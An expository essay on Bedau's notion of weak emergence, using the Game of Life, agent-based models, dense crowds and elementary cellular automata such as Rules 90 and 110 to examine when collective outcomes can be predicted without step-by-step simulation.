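# Weak Emergence and Predicting Collective Outcomes Without Simulation

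## What it means to predict a collective outcome without simulating it

Traffic jams, bank runs and crowd crushes are collective outcomes, which happen to a group but result entirely from what its members do. The members' rules of behaviour and starting positions therefore determine the outcome, but someone who knew them all would still have to work out what it is. For any fixed date, this can in principle be done by simulation, which means running the rules forward to that date, by hand or on a computer. Philosophers, mathematicians and physicists have asked when a quicker method exists. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gave the cases without one their usual name, calling an outcome weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules but can be derived only by simulation.

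### The Game of Life

The usual teaching example is the Game of Life, which the Cambridge mathematician John Horton Conway devised and which Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, introduced to the public. The board is an endless grid of square cells, each either live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. Time moves in ticks, and at each tick the same rule applies to all cells at once:

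- A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. Otherwise it stays dead.

A horizontal row of three live cells at tick 0 becomes a column at tick 1. Each end cell has one live neighbour, so it dies. The middle cell has two, so it stays live. The dead cells directly above and below the middle each touch all three live cells, so they become live. No other dead cell touches three, so the rest stay dead. By the same rules, the column becomes the original row again at the next tick. Conway called this pattern a blinker. Because it repeats every two ticks, it is a row at even ticks and a column at odd ones, so we can predict a column at tick 1,000,001 without working through the ticks in between.

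A row of four live cells takes a little longer to settle. At the first tick the end cells die and two new cells appear above and two below, forming a block two cells wide and three high. At the second tick the block's two middle cells die because each has five live neighbours, the corners survive, and one new cell appears on each side. The six live cells now form a ring that never changes.

This section uses Bedau's terms. The *microstate* is the full state of every part, here which cells are live. A *macrostate* is a property of the whole built from those states, such as the number of live cells or whether the pattern has stopped changing. Interesting macrostates typically average over the parts and so discard information. The *microdynamic* is the rule by which the parts change from one moment to the next. *Simulation* means applying the microdynamic step by step from a starting state,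 and it takes more computation the further ahead one wants to look.

Conway played out longer rows, up to twenty cells. A row of five ends as four blinkers, and a row of six vanishes. A row of ten becomes an oscillator that repeats every 15 ticks, rows of fourteen and fifteen vanish, a row of sixteen ends as eight blinkers, and a row of twenty leaves two small square blocks. Nothing in these results suggests a formula for a row of *n* cells.

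The best-known hard case, the "R pentomino", starts with only five cells. Three form a column, with one more to the right of the top cell and one to the left of the middle cell. Conway followed it for 460 ticks and could not tell whether it would settle. Gary Filipski and Brad Morgan, at Case Western Reserve University, followed it until it did. Gardner reports that after 1,103 ticks only fixed shapes, blinkers and six gliders remain. Gliders are five-cell patterns that travel diagonally across the board. Decades later, Bedau knew of no way to reach that result except to run the pattern step by step, though he also knew of no proof that simulation is the only way.

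### From cells to people

The Game of Life is one of many *cellular automata*, which are grids of cells, each in one of a few states, with a fixed rule that updates each cell based on the states of nearby cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* introduces them with the example of a row of students in a classroom. A student wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of the two classmates beside her wears one now. She goes without a hat if neither does, because hats then seem out of fashion, or if both do, because hats then seem too common to be stylish.

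An *agent-based model* takes the same idea further. It is a program that represents each individual and its rules separately and lets the individuals interact. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* lists its parts as a collection of agents with their states, the rules of interaction, and an environment. An agent's state can be as simple as the colour of a cell, so a cellular automaton is a simple agent-based model. *Macroeconomic and financial management in an uncertain world* (2021) describes agents that are people, businesses or institutions and differ in size, location, resources and history. Agents can also be computer programs. Each agent usually interacts only with its neighbours, in space or in a network.

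The same terms apply to a model of a stock market, where the microstate is what every trader holds and offers, the microdynamic is the set of trading rules, and the price is a macrostate. Traders react to the price that their own orders have produced, which is why, as *An agent-based model for designing a financial market that works well* (2019) puts it, the market's behaviour is not a simple sum of theirs. An important difference from Conway's game, whose rule is exact and known, is that a modeller of an economy has to guess the rules. *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models* (2013) counts ten or more parameters and behavioural choices in even the simplest such models, enough to make the results look arbitrary.

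### Prediction, explanation and cost

We can predict an outcome without knowing why it happens. Simulating the R pentomino shows every cell of the final debris, but doesn't explain why the pattern settles at tick 1,103 rather than 900. Bedau concedes that derivations by simulation contain so much accidental detail that they can hide a simpler explanation at the level of the whole.

People can also understand how a system works without having a formula that predicts its outcome. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) compares a pendulum with a pinball machine. An ideal pendulum's position at time *t* is *A* cos(*ωt*), where *A* is the amplitude of the swing and *ω* its angular frequency. This formula gives any later position without working through the swings in between. The mechanics of pinball are understood just as well, and an engineer with a good enough recording could explain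 the ball's path afterwards, bounce by bounce, but she has no such formula to predict where it will end up.

A second distinction is between what one can predict in principle and what one can predict with a practical amount of computation. Every outcome of Conway's game at a given tick is predictable in principle, since the rule and the starting pattern determine it. Bedau imagines someone who calculates at superhuman speed and notes that she would still have to simulate the game, only faster. Whether a method with less computation exists depends on the problem, and Tabatabaei Ghomi gives an example in which the steps saved are easy to count. One bacterium divides in two every generation, its descendants do the same, and none dies. The task is to find how many there are after *n* generations.

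1. Go through the generations and add one newcomer for every bacterium present. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions, more than a billion for *n* = 30.
2. Keep only the running total and double it each generation. For *n* = 30 this takes 30 steps.
3. Compute 2ⁿ directly. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of *n*, so 30 generations need a handful of multiplications.

All three methods give the same number. The first is a full simulation. The second still steps through time but doesn't represent individual bacteria, which accounts for nearly all the reduction in computation.

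Tabatabaei Ghomi also stresses that prediction comes in degrees. Forecasts differ in accuracy, precision, how far ahead they reach and how many kinds of cases they cover, and even the best scientific forecasts are imperfect in all these respects. Calling a crowd or a market unpredictable is therefore not very informative unless we specify what we wanted to know about it.

### Five questions about a collective

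The *state question* asks for the exact later state of the whole, such as where each person in a packed square will stand in ten minutes. This looks hopeless for a real crowd. *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds* (Gu, Guiselin and colleagues, 2025) calls the motion of thousands of tightly packed people a "formidable many-body problem". The question can be easy to answer for an idealised crowd. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, considers people who will each join in something, such as a riot, once a certain number of others have joined. (Granovetter calls that number a "threshold"; here it is called a "joining point" to avoid confusion with the threshold question below.) Suppose that everyone can see the whole crowd, and let *F*(*r*) be the number of people whose joining point is *r* or lower. Once *r* people are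 in, *F*(*r*) people are willing to be in, so the crowd stops growing at the first *r* for which *F*(*r*) = *r*.

Granovetter compared two groups of 100 people. In the first, the joining points are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. *F*(*r*) is always one more than *r* until everybody has joined, so all 100 riot. The second group is identical except that the person with joining point 1 has joining point 2 instead. Then *F*(1) = 1, so only one person riots. The calculation also identifies who takes part, without tracking each person's behavior. But it requires every joining point to be exact, and an error in just one can change the predicted number of rioters from 100 to 1.

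The *event question* asks whether a given thing will ever happen, regardless of when. In an economy, it might be whether a particular set of firms and lenders, each following fixed rules, ever slides into a general crisis. The absence of a big shock doesn't rule this out, because small local shocks can have large effects across the system in models of this type, according to *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models*. A simulation can show that the event happens if it occurs during the run, but in general it cannot show that the event never happens, since it might occur one step after the run was stopped. Simulation settled the question for the R pentomino only because the pattern fell into a cycle. Bedau points out that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Life pattern will ever stabilise.

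A *distribution question* is about how often each outcome occurs across many runs. Market modellers mostly work on this kind of question. *Design and Analysis of an Extreme-Scale, High-Performance, and Modular Agent-Based Simulation Platform* (2025) cites a survey by Robert Axtell and Doyle Farmer in which agent-based models of financial markets reproduced the distribution of price changes and the way volatile periods cluster together. A model can reproduce both patterns and still be useless for predicting the price on a particular day.

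The *threshold question* is at what value of some quantity a collective starts to behave differently. Pamplona's San Fermín festival is a clear example. Before the opening ceremony, people fill a square about 50 metres long and 20 wide. They arrive gradually, so researchers can watch the motion change as the density rises, according to Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules*. *Exploring Dense Crowd Dynamics* (2025) reports that above about four people per square metre, the crowd begins to swing in large circular orbits that carry hundreds of people along with nobody directing them. A press summary from Nature Asia gives the period as 18 seconds and adds that Gu's team found the same oscillation in footage of the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg, where 21 people died. A steward who knows this threshold can act on it without predicting anyone's path.

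The last type is the *bound question*: how bad can the outcome get, whatever the details? Suppose that forty of the hundred potential rioters will each join only after more than sixty others have. Then the riot can never exceed sixty people, because the first of the forty to join would need more than sixty people already rioting, and there are only sixty others. This argument requires no information about those sixty. Conway's game has similar bounds. Conway proved that no finite pattern can travel horizontally or vertically through empty space faster than one cell every two ticks, so a spaceship (his word for any travelling pattern) needs at least 200 ticks to cross 100 empty cells in those directions, even if no one has discovered that spaceship yet. A bound may be far from what usually happens, but that is often acceptable when the concern is safety.

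### What counts as doing without a simulation

An answer counts as a prediction without simulation if it does not step every individual through time. It may still use a computer or time steps. Formulas qualify, such as those for the pendulum and the bacteria.

A theorem about the microdynamic can also predict a collective outcome without simulating it, as in the classroom with the hats. If only one student, in the middle of a very long row, wears a hat, then two classes later exactly two students wear hats, two seats to the left and right of the first. After four classes there are again exactly two hats, four seats out, and the same holds at every further doubling, so after 1,024 classes the two hats are 1,024 seats out on either side. This happens because the rule depends only on whether the number of neighbouring hats is odd, so influences that reach a seat by two routes cancel. Gardner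 describes a two-dimensional relative, due to Edward Fredkin of MIT, under which any starting pattern eventually turns into four copies of itself. Fredkin's rule is about as simple as Conway's, but it has a theorem that predicts far ahead from any start, while Conway's has no known equivalent. The simplicity of a rule is therefore a poor guide to whether a shortcut exists.

Equations for averages also count as prediction without simulation. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* contrasts an agent-based model of an epidemic, which represents each person as susceptible, infected or recovered, with older equations that track only the total in each category. These equations also advance through time, but they track three numbers whether the town has a thousand inhabitants or ten million. They treat everyone in a category as alike, so a modeller who wants people to avoid neighbours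 with visible symptoms will soon want to represent individuals again.

The remaining tool is a fitted stand-in, a quick statistical summary of what a slow simulation does. It is a shortcut only for later users, because someone has to run the simulation first. In Bedau's simple example, one starts Life from many random patterns, records how many produce a glider within a hundred ticks, and writes the result as a law that a random pattern does so with probability *k*. The law then gives the odds for a new random pattern without another run. It doesn't apply to designed patterns, because *k* was estimated from random ones.

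Where none of these tools applies, the only ways to learn the outcome are to run a model of the system or to wait for it to happen. Running a model requires knowing the rules and having a computer that runs the model faster than the real system unfolds. *The Dynamics of Crowd Disasters* analyses an outcome that people lived through, using video recordings of the accident at the Hajj pilgrimage on 12 January 2006. The flow of people had dropped below a critical level more than thirty minutes before the accident, and about ten minutes before it the crowd's motion became turbulent, with surges that nobody in it could control. These signs were identified too late to help the pilgrims in the recordings, but an automated system that watched for them could give stewards at a later gathering time to divide the crowd or relieve the pressure.

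## Weak and strong emergence

Emergence is the idea that a whole can depend on its parts and still be in some sense independent of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the example of a tornado, which depends on the air, water and dust that make it up, yet someone can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any particle physics. The idea sounds close to a contradiction, and theories of emergence differ mainly in how they define independence.

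Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* (2003) starts with the least demanding meaning of emergence. A property is *nominally* emergent if the whole can have it and the parts can't. For example, a circle has a shape, but the points on it don't. This independence from the parts is minimal, because anyone who knows that the points all lie at the same distance from a centre can immediately infer that they form a circle. Weak emergence adds the condition that the property can be worked out only by simulation. Strong emergence instead adds that the whole has causal powers that don't come from the parts.

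### Bedau's definition

Bedau's 1997 definition counts a macrostate as weakly emergent exactly when two things hold: the microdynamic and the system's external conditions are together enough to derive it, and the derivation is possible only by simulation.

The external conditions are whatever affects the parts from outside the system. For a Life pattern, they are just the starting pattern. For a square that people enter and leave, they include every arrival and departure. If the microdynamic involves chance, they also include the result of every chance event. This lets the definition cover open and random systems, but the derivation then uses facts that no forecaster has beforehand, and Bedau concedes that such macrostates are predictable only "in principle".

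The condition "only by simulation" excludes the circle and also some cellular automata. In a game that Bedau calls Spreading Life, a dead cell becomes live if at least one neighbour is live, and live cells never die. A single live cell therefore grows into a square with sides of 2*t* + 1 cells after *t* ticks. Anyone can calculate, without running the game, that it has 2,001², or 4,004,001, live cells at tick 1,000.

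Whether an outcome is weakly emergent depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone discovered a shortcut for predicting a pattern in the Game of Life, we would learn that its outcome had never been weakly emergent. Bedau imagines a superhuman calculator, which he calls "Laplacian" after Pierre-Simon Laplace's imagined intellect that knows the state of the whole universe. Even this calculator could not skip any steps in deriving a weakly emergent outcome. He concludes that the need to simulate is a formal fact about derivations, not a result of human limitations or slow computers.

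A claim of weak emergence is hard to establish because it requires that no shorter derivation exists. Bedau replies that the claim can have good empirical support without a proof. That seems right for patterns that many people have tried and failed to find a shorter derivation for, but this support is weaker than the phrase "formal fact" might suggest.

### Growth, gliders and statistical laws

Bedau asks whether the R pentomino grows forever, meaning that its number of live cells eventually passes every limit. A *glider gun* does, because it stays in place and keeps emitting gliders, each of which adds five live cells. The R pentomino also emits gliders, so it might have grown forever too, but running it to tick 1,103 shows that it doesn't. The debris left behind fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells, and the escaped gliders travel forever but don't multiply. Bedau counts this end to the growth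 as weakly emergent.

His other example is the property *G* of quickly producing a glider, which he defines as showing a glider that survives for at least twelve ticks within the first hundred. For some patterns, a moment's thought shows whether they have *G*. An empty board lacks it, and so does a full one, because every cell has eight neighbours and dies at the first tick. A lone glider has it. For most patterns there is no such argument. Bedau shows two similar-looking random starting patterns, one of which produces a glider by tick 26 while the other has produced none by tick 115.

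Even so, Bedau concedes that *G* obeys the simple statistical law described earlier, and that most random patterns have it. Two close variants of Life have even simpler laws. In 3-3 Life, birth and survival both require exactly three live neighbours, and in 2-2 Life both require exactly two. Bedau reports that every starting pattern in 3-3 Life quickly shrinks to a few isolated shapes that stay fixed or oscillate, while almost every pattern in 2-2 Life grows into a spreading, disordered "slime". After a little experimenting, one can predict either result for a new pattern without running it.

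Bedau still calls growth in these games weakly emergent. A derivation in his sense must be exact and certain, and it may start only from the rule and the starting pattern. The laws come from watching earlier runs, so they don't qualify as premises. Because this standard is strict, an outcome can be weakly emergent and still easy to predict, provided that somebody has seen enough similar cases and the prediction doesn't have to specify every cell.

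Bedau's most elaborate example is a model of evolution by the physicist Norman Packard. Simulated creatures search a grid for food, and their offspring inherit their search strategies with random mutations. Bedau and colleagues let each creature's mutation rate evolve too. Across many runs, the rates tended to fall between 0.001 and 0.01, near the transition between a population stuck with one strategy and one that keeps losing what it has learned. When the experimenters scrambled every creature's strategy, the rates rose sharply and later returned to their former level. No rule in the model specifies this band, and Bedau knows of no way to derive it except by simulation. Once researchers know the band, they can use it to predict how the population will respond to the next shock.

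### Strong emergence

The British philosopher C. D. Broad gave the classic statement of a stronger view in 1925. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, Broad held that the characteristic properties of a whole made of *A*, *B* and *C* in a certain arrangement are emergent if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from complete knowledge of *A*, *B* and *C* in isolation or in other arrangements. The parts still determine these properties, because every whole with the same composition and arrangement has them. But the law connecting the parts to the properties is basic and doesn't follow from the laws for simpler arrangements.

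Conway's Game of Life has no such laws. The same rule applies to every cell, whether it is in a blinker or in the middle of the R pentomino's debris. A strongly emergent Life pattern would need an extra rule that applied only inside patterns of that kind.

Views like Broad's seemed attractive when nobody could derive the behaviour of chemical compounds and living things from their parts. These views lost ground soon afterwards, when quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry explained many of the connections between the parts and the whole. Broad's test is therefore risky, because a failure to deduce something may only reflect the limits of science at the time.

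Timothy O'Connor's version (1994) relies on causal power instead. As Bedau reports it, a property of an object is emergent if it meets four conditions:

- It *supervenes* on the properties of the parts, meaning that it can't differ unless they do.
- None of the parts has it.
- It is not a structural property, which would consist merely in how the parts are arranged.
- It directly influences how the parts behave.

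The last condition is called downward causation, and O'Connor means by it an influence that doesn't work through the powers of the parts.

People who accept strong emergence today mostly do so because of the mind. David Chalmers, quoted in the blog post *Two concepts of emergence* (brontosaurusrex, 2020), calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if it arises from a lower-level domain but truths about it are not deducible from that domain even in principle. Consciousness is the leading candidate, since a complete description of a brain seems to leave open what its owner's experience is like. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, makes a case that free will is strongly emergent. We seem, from the inside, to choose freely, and this ability to bring things about looks quite different from anything that law-governed particles do. She also finds that most existing arguments for strong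 emergence in complex systems, ordinary objects and consciousness fail, though some cases remain open.

Bedau objects that strong emergence is "uncomfortably like magic", because nothing about the parts explains where the new powers come from. He also uses the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's argument that if earlier physical events are enough to move a particle, an emergent power can't affect its motion unless it breaks physical law. Bedau's own kind of downward causation avoids this problem. He describes a glider gun that fires every 46 ticks, so that one cell in the line of fire is live for four ticks, dead for 42, then live again. The gun causes this pattern, but it is made up only of cells following Conway's rule, so its causal power isn't separate from theirs.

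Bedau's main complaint is that strong emergence plays no useful role in science. O'Connor's evidence for it was proposals by Michael Polanyi about embryonic cells and Roger Sperry about consciousness. Bedau found that the philosophical literature kept citing the same papers, by then about 25 years old, and saw no active research programme behind them. This is good evidence that scientists have had little use for the idea. It is weaker against the argument from consciousness, which rests on what seems impossible to deduce, not on a research programme. Bedau himself accepts that consciousness still resists explanation in terms of its parts.

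Those arguments concern single minds, whereas Schmickl (2022), in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, looks for strong emergence in the Game of Life. Simple equations for averages predicted the game's large-scale behaviour well once Schmickl had fitted them to simulation data, but a model that worked upwards from the cells failed. The failure shows that this way of getting from cells to averages doesn't work, but not that the large-scale behaviour has a source other than the cell rule, because the simulations that supplied the data used no other rule. Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes, in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, appeal to the proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Some questions about Life are undecidable in the same way even though its rule fixes every cell at every tick, so undecidability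 by itself doesn't imply any new causal power.

### Other meanings of "weak"

Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if truths about it are *unexpected* given the principles of the lower-level domain. This differs from Bedau's definition because surprise depends on the observer and fades with experience, while the existence of a shortcut does not. Under Fredkin's rule, for example, any pattern turns into four copies of itself. The copying surprises most people who know only the rule, so it is weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense, but not in Bedau's, because a theorem predicts it. Conversely, the slime in 2-2 Life no longer surprises anyone who has watched a few runs, but its exact shape is still weakly emergent in Bedau's sense.

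Wilson uses "Weak emergence", with a capital W, in a third sense. She asks how a higher-level feature can make a causal difference of its own if physical events already have physical causes. The proposal associated with her is that each causal power of the feature is identical to a power of the underlying physical state, but the feature has only some of that state's powers. For instance, a headache makes people reach for painkillers. The underlying brain state does this too, but it also has many other effects that depend on its exact physical details. The headache is therefore distinct from the brain state but adds no new causal power.

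Wilson's account of Weak emergence does not depend on simulation. A feature could be Weakly emergent even if a simple formula predicted it. A Life pattern that only a simulation can predict might not qualify, because its powers might not be related to those of its cells in the way Wilson requires. From here on, "weak emergence" means Bedau's notion, which is the one that bears on prediction.

### What counts as a simulation?

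Bedau explains simulation as adding up the local interactions between parts and repeating this through time. His critics have asked where simulation ends and other reasoning begins. This is hard to say even for the R pentomino, because deriving its outcome takes both simulation and ordinary mathematics. Programs skip the empty regions of the endless board because the rule implies that a dead cell with only dead neighbours stays dead. Showing that the pattern *never* grows again after tick 1,103 takes a short proof, which no run, however long, could replace: the fixed shapes don't change, the blinkers repeat, and the gliders have nothing left to hit.

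A defender can reply that "only by simulation" means that every derivation must include a simulation, though it may include other steps. But on this reading, too many patterns may count as weakly emergent. We also predict a blinker by working through two ticks and then arguing that the cycle will continue, yet Bedau treats blinkers as easy cases that need no simulation.

The choice of parts raises a further difficulty. Bedau says that it shifts with our interests, so that a trader might be a part of a market in one study and a whole made of neurons in another. Suppose that fluid circulates around a sphere at one constant speed in the northern half and another in the southern half. Computing each half separately is not a simulation, even if someone declares the halves to be the "parts", because a formula gives each half's position at any later time without going through the times in between.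 A simulation thus has to step through time as well as represent the parts. However, most natural systems change continuously, so the modeller chooses the size of the step. Even in Life, where the rules define the ticks, the Hashlife algorithm can compute exact results while skipping many of them.

These cases suggest that weak emergence comes in degrees, as Bedau accepted in 2003. He distinguished outcomes that no shortcut could reach even in principle, outcomes whose shortcut is too long to use in practice, and outcomes that would take an infinite simulation. The philosopher Paul Hovda then proposed measuring emergence by the amount of simulation that a derivation needs. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) calls this the most precise formal definition he knows, though he doesn't commit to a way of measuring. On such a scale, the blinker needs two ticks, while the R pentomino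 needs 1,103 as far as anyone knows. The amounts depend on what other reasoning we allow. For example, we couldn't get from two ticks of a blinker to all the later ones without mathematical induction. Still, such a measure suits forecasting better than a yes-or-no test because it shows how much work a prediction takes.

### Trivial and patternless cases

The definition is also broad. Any arbitrary combination of Life cells might be derivable only by simulation, and so might a knife's ability to slice bread, if we start from its molecules. Bedau accepts this, regarding weak emergence as "the rule rather than the exception", and says that science's task is to find the interesting cases.

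Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, argues that Bedau's definition is too broad. If a cellular automaton goes from one random-looking state to another, and we can find out which only by simulating it, the definition counts the result as emergent even though it contains no pattern to explain. Berenstain therefore also requires the macrostate to be *algorithmically compressible*, meaning that it has a description shorter than a list of every cell's state. Her example is a grid of 144 cells, 28 of them black. The full list takes 144 bits, and she counts 29 bits for a description that names only the black cells. That count is too low, because identifying one of 144 cells takes about seven bits. The state is still compressible, because a code that numbers all the possible ways to place 28 black cells needs only 99 bits.

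But the condition excludes less than she intends. Any grid with many more dead cells than live ones is compressible in this way, even if the live cells are scattered at random. The slime in 2-2 Life also meets the condition. Bedau grew it from 30 live cells inside a ten-by-ten square, and after 1,000 ticks such a slime can cover about four million cells. The rule, the starting pattern and the number of ticks form a very short description that reproduces all of them. Berenstain favours Kolmogorov complexity, which measures an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nearly everything that grows from a small start under a simple rule is compressible by that measure.

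A more important requirement, which she takes from the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross, is that a real pattern be *projectible*, meaning that it holds for cases not yet observed. An analyst can draw many curves through a stock's past prices but wants one that will still fit next month. The law that 2-2 Life produces spreading slime is projectible, while the arrangement of cells in one patch of slime is little help in predicting the next patch. Projectibility also seems closer to what makes a collective pattern worth knowing about.

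### Is it about us or about the world?

Wilson has a more basic objection, which Berenstain quotes and tries to answer. Whether we can derive a macrostate without simulation is a question about knowledge. A macrostate that we can't derive that way could still be nothing over and above the microstates, so Wilson doubts that Bedau has described any real independence in nature. She doesn't think a large-scale pattern establishes it either, since she sees no reason why patterns should have causal powers of their own.

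Berenstain replies that some limits on knowledge reflect facts that hold for every possible knower. Georg Cantor proved that nobody can pair off the whole numbers with the real numbers, and we don't attribute this to limited intelligence. She also borrows a comparison from the philosopher Baker. Textbooks define irrational numbers as those that one cannot express as a ratio of two whole numbers. This definition mentions what people can do, but it describes the numbers. In his 2008 paper, Bedau similarly argues that an explanation by simulation has to "crawl the causal web", following each local cause to its effects, because the web itself is complex, whether or not anyone is there to explain it.

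These replies establish that weak emergence is objective, but not that it has the kind of independence Wilson wants, because a fact about the length of derivations can be objective without giving the whole any causal power of its own. Objectivity is enough for prediction, because if no shortcut exists, even a better forecaster won't find one.

Bedau claims that certain cases also have an explanation more general than the history of their parts. A disorderly Life pattern might happen to emit six evenly spaced gliders, just as a glider gun would. The history of every cell explains both streams, but the gun's stream also has a general explanation, because any gun of that type would have produced it. In his everyday example, a transit strike puts so many extra cars on the road that everyone in an office arrives late. One could trace each car that blocked another, but this would obscure that different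 cars would have produced the same jam. The general explanation is that the strike pushed traffic above a critical density.

The contrast with the gun is less clear-cut than Bedau suggests. He says the stream would survive changes to the pattern as long as the result was still a gun of the right kind, which comes close to saying it would survive any change that didn't stop it. A better test is to change the details without regard to the outcome and see whether the outcome stays the same. The slime passes, since two starting patterns that differed in the position of one live cell both grew into similar slime within 50 ticks. A glider gun can fail, because a single wrong cell may wreck it. The traffic jam passes as long as the density stays above the critical level, so someone can predict it by counting cars, without knowing who is driving them.

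## What is proved about computational irreducibility

A system is *computationally irreducible*, a term due to the physicist Stephen Wolfram, if no way of learning its later state is substantially faster than running it. A long failure to find a shortcut doesn't prove that none exists. Computer scientists have proofs about the irreducibility of some systems, although these usually establish less than people think.

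### Wolfram's claim

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, starts by observing that a computer is itself a physical system. A computer can use a formula to predict a pendulum's state before the pendulum reaches it, because the computer performs more sophisticated computations than the pendulum can. If the system is itself a universal computer, meaning that it can carry out any program given a suitable starting state, no computer is more sophisticated, so none can predict it in this way in general. Wolfram concluded that all such systems are irreducible, and suggested that most physical systems might be too.

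Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, set out a proof that a universal computer can't be made much faster on every input. Suppose it could. A universal machine can run any program with little delay, so every program would become faster too. But by the time hierarchy theorem, some problems can be solved in about *n*² log² *n* steps but not in *n*² steps, where *n* is the size of the input. A general speed-up therefore can't exceed a factor of about log² *n*. This excludes a shortcut that works for all programs, but some programs that a universal machine can run are still easy to predict, such as one that prints the same digit forever.

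Wolfram also claimed that irreducibility is common, but this is a conjecture. He had sorted cellular automata into four classes by how their patterns looked, which *Emergence* (2025) summarises as uniform, periodic, fractal, and complex without repetition. In 1985 he wrote that class 4 was "strongly suspected" to be universal in general and that he expected most of class 3 to be irreducible. Proofs of universality existed for only a few automata. The classes are also a poor guide to irreducibility, since Rule 90 produces class 3 disorder from a random start and still has an excellent shortcut.

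### Rule 90 and Rule 110

Rules 90 and 110 are two of the 256 *elementary* cellular automata. Each has a single row of cells that are 0 or 1, and a cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, and the rule's number is that list read as a binary number.

Rule 90 is the hat rule from the classroom. Each cell becomes the exclusive-or of its two neighbours, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. After 64 steps, a cell is the exclusive-or of the starting values of the two cells 64 places away, because the other starting values cancel in the same way that left only two hats at every doubling. The same holds for any other power of two, used as both the number of steps and the distance.

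To find a cell's state after a million steps, we can therefore split the million into powers of two:

1,000,000 = 524,288 + 262,144 + 131,072 + 65,536 + 16,384 + 512 + 64

There are seven terms because 1,000,000 has seven ones in binary. Each term is a single jump that doubles the number of starting cells involved, so the answer depends on 2⁷ = 128 starting cells. It is 1 if an odd number of them start as 1. Plain simulation would apply the rule a trillion times to get the same answer.

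The shortcut works because Rule 90 is *linear*, meaning that the effect of a starting pattern is the exclusive-or of the effects of its separate 1s. Goles, Meunier and colleagues (2009), in *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata*, describe how two people, Alice and Bob, can use this when each knows half of the starting row. Each works out the result as if the other half were blank. Alice then sends Bob her answer, which for Rule 90 is a single bit however long the row is, and he combines it with his.

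Rule 110 is just as easy to state. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives it as follows. A 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and all other cells stay as they are. But this rule isn't linear. A lone 1 turns into 11, with the new 1 on the left. If the effects of separate 1s combined as they do in Rule 90, two adjacent 1s would turn into 101, but they turn into 111. The method of jumping by powers of two therefore fails, and nobody knows a comparable replacement.

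Cook had proved that Rule 110 is universal. His construction encodes a program and its data in a central stretch of cells, with one repeating pattern filling the row to the left and another to the right.

### Predicting a fixed number of steps

Suppose we want the state of one cell of Rule 110 after *t* steps, given all the starting cells that could affect it. Simulation takes about *t*² updates on an ordinary computer, or *t* rounds on a parallel one with one processor per cell. For an automaton in *d* dimensions, Griffeath and Moore's *Life Without Death is P-complete* gives *t*^(*d*+1) updates or *t* rounds. Prediction is therefore in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by some power of the input's size.

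Parallel processors can speed up Rule 90 by combining the 128 relevant cells in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in seven rounds. The class NC contains the problems that a reasonable number of processors can solve in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input's size. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P are not in NC, but nobody has proved it. The most likely examples are the *P-complete* problems, which are problems in P into which every other problem in P can easily be translated. A fast parallel method for one of them would therefore give one for all of P.

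Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, proved that predicting *t* steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. Cook's proof of universality was not enough to show this, because the computers he built inside Rule 110 seemed to need exponentially many steps. Neary and Woods showed that polynomially many are enough.

If P and NC are the same class, this result excludes no shortcut. If they differ, it excludes a parallel method as fast as the one for Rule 90, but smaller savings remain possible. For example, a method that needed only √*t* rounds would reduce a million rounds to a thousand without contradicting what Neary and Woods proved. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, therefore claim too much when they write that computing a cell of Rule 110 requires simulating each step "without shortcuts". Their main argument, that machine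 learning needs more sequential computation and not only more parallel hardware, relies on the weaker claim that no parallel method is as fast as the one for Rule 90. They list the belief that P and NC differ as an assumption and note that an approximate parallel answer may be good enough in practice.

Predicting even a very restricted system can be P-complete. Griffeath and Moore's example is a variant of Life in which a dead cell becomes live if exactly three neighbours are live, and live cells never die, so each cell changes at most once.

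### Questions about unlimited time

Event questions, such as whether a Life pattern will ever settle, can be *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. The standard example is Alan Turing's halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose that some algorithm always answered it correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The algorithm would be wrong about this program, so no such algorithm can exist.

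Undecidability carries over to any system that can imitate a computer. Since a Life pattern can be built to run any given program and settle only if the program stops, a method that could always tell whether patterns settle would solve the halting problem. According to *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024), it is undecidable whether a given central segment in Rule 110 will ever produce a certain kind of glider, labelled F. Undecidability also arises outside grids. In 1990 Cristopher Moore described a particle that imitates a computer as it moves smoothly through a three-dimensional field of forces. Its long-term behaviour is undecidable even given its exact starting position.

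Jarkko Kari's 1994 theorem concerns the rules of cellular automata, not their starting patterns. The *limit set* of a cellular automaton contains the configurations that can still occur after arbitrarily many steps. Kari proved that every property of limit sets is undecidable unless all automata have it or none do. So no general method exists for determining from a rule what long-run behaviour it allows, though people can still work this out for particular rules.

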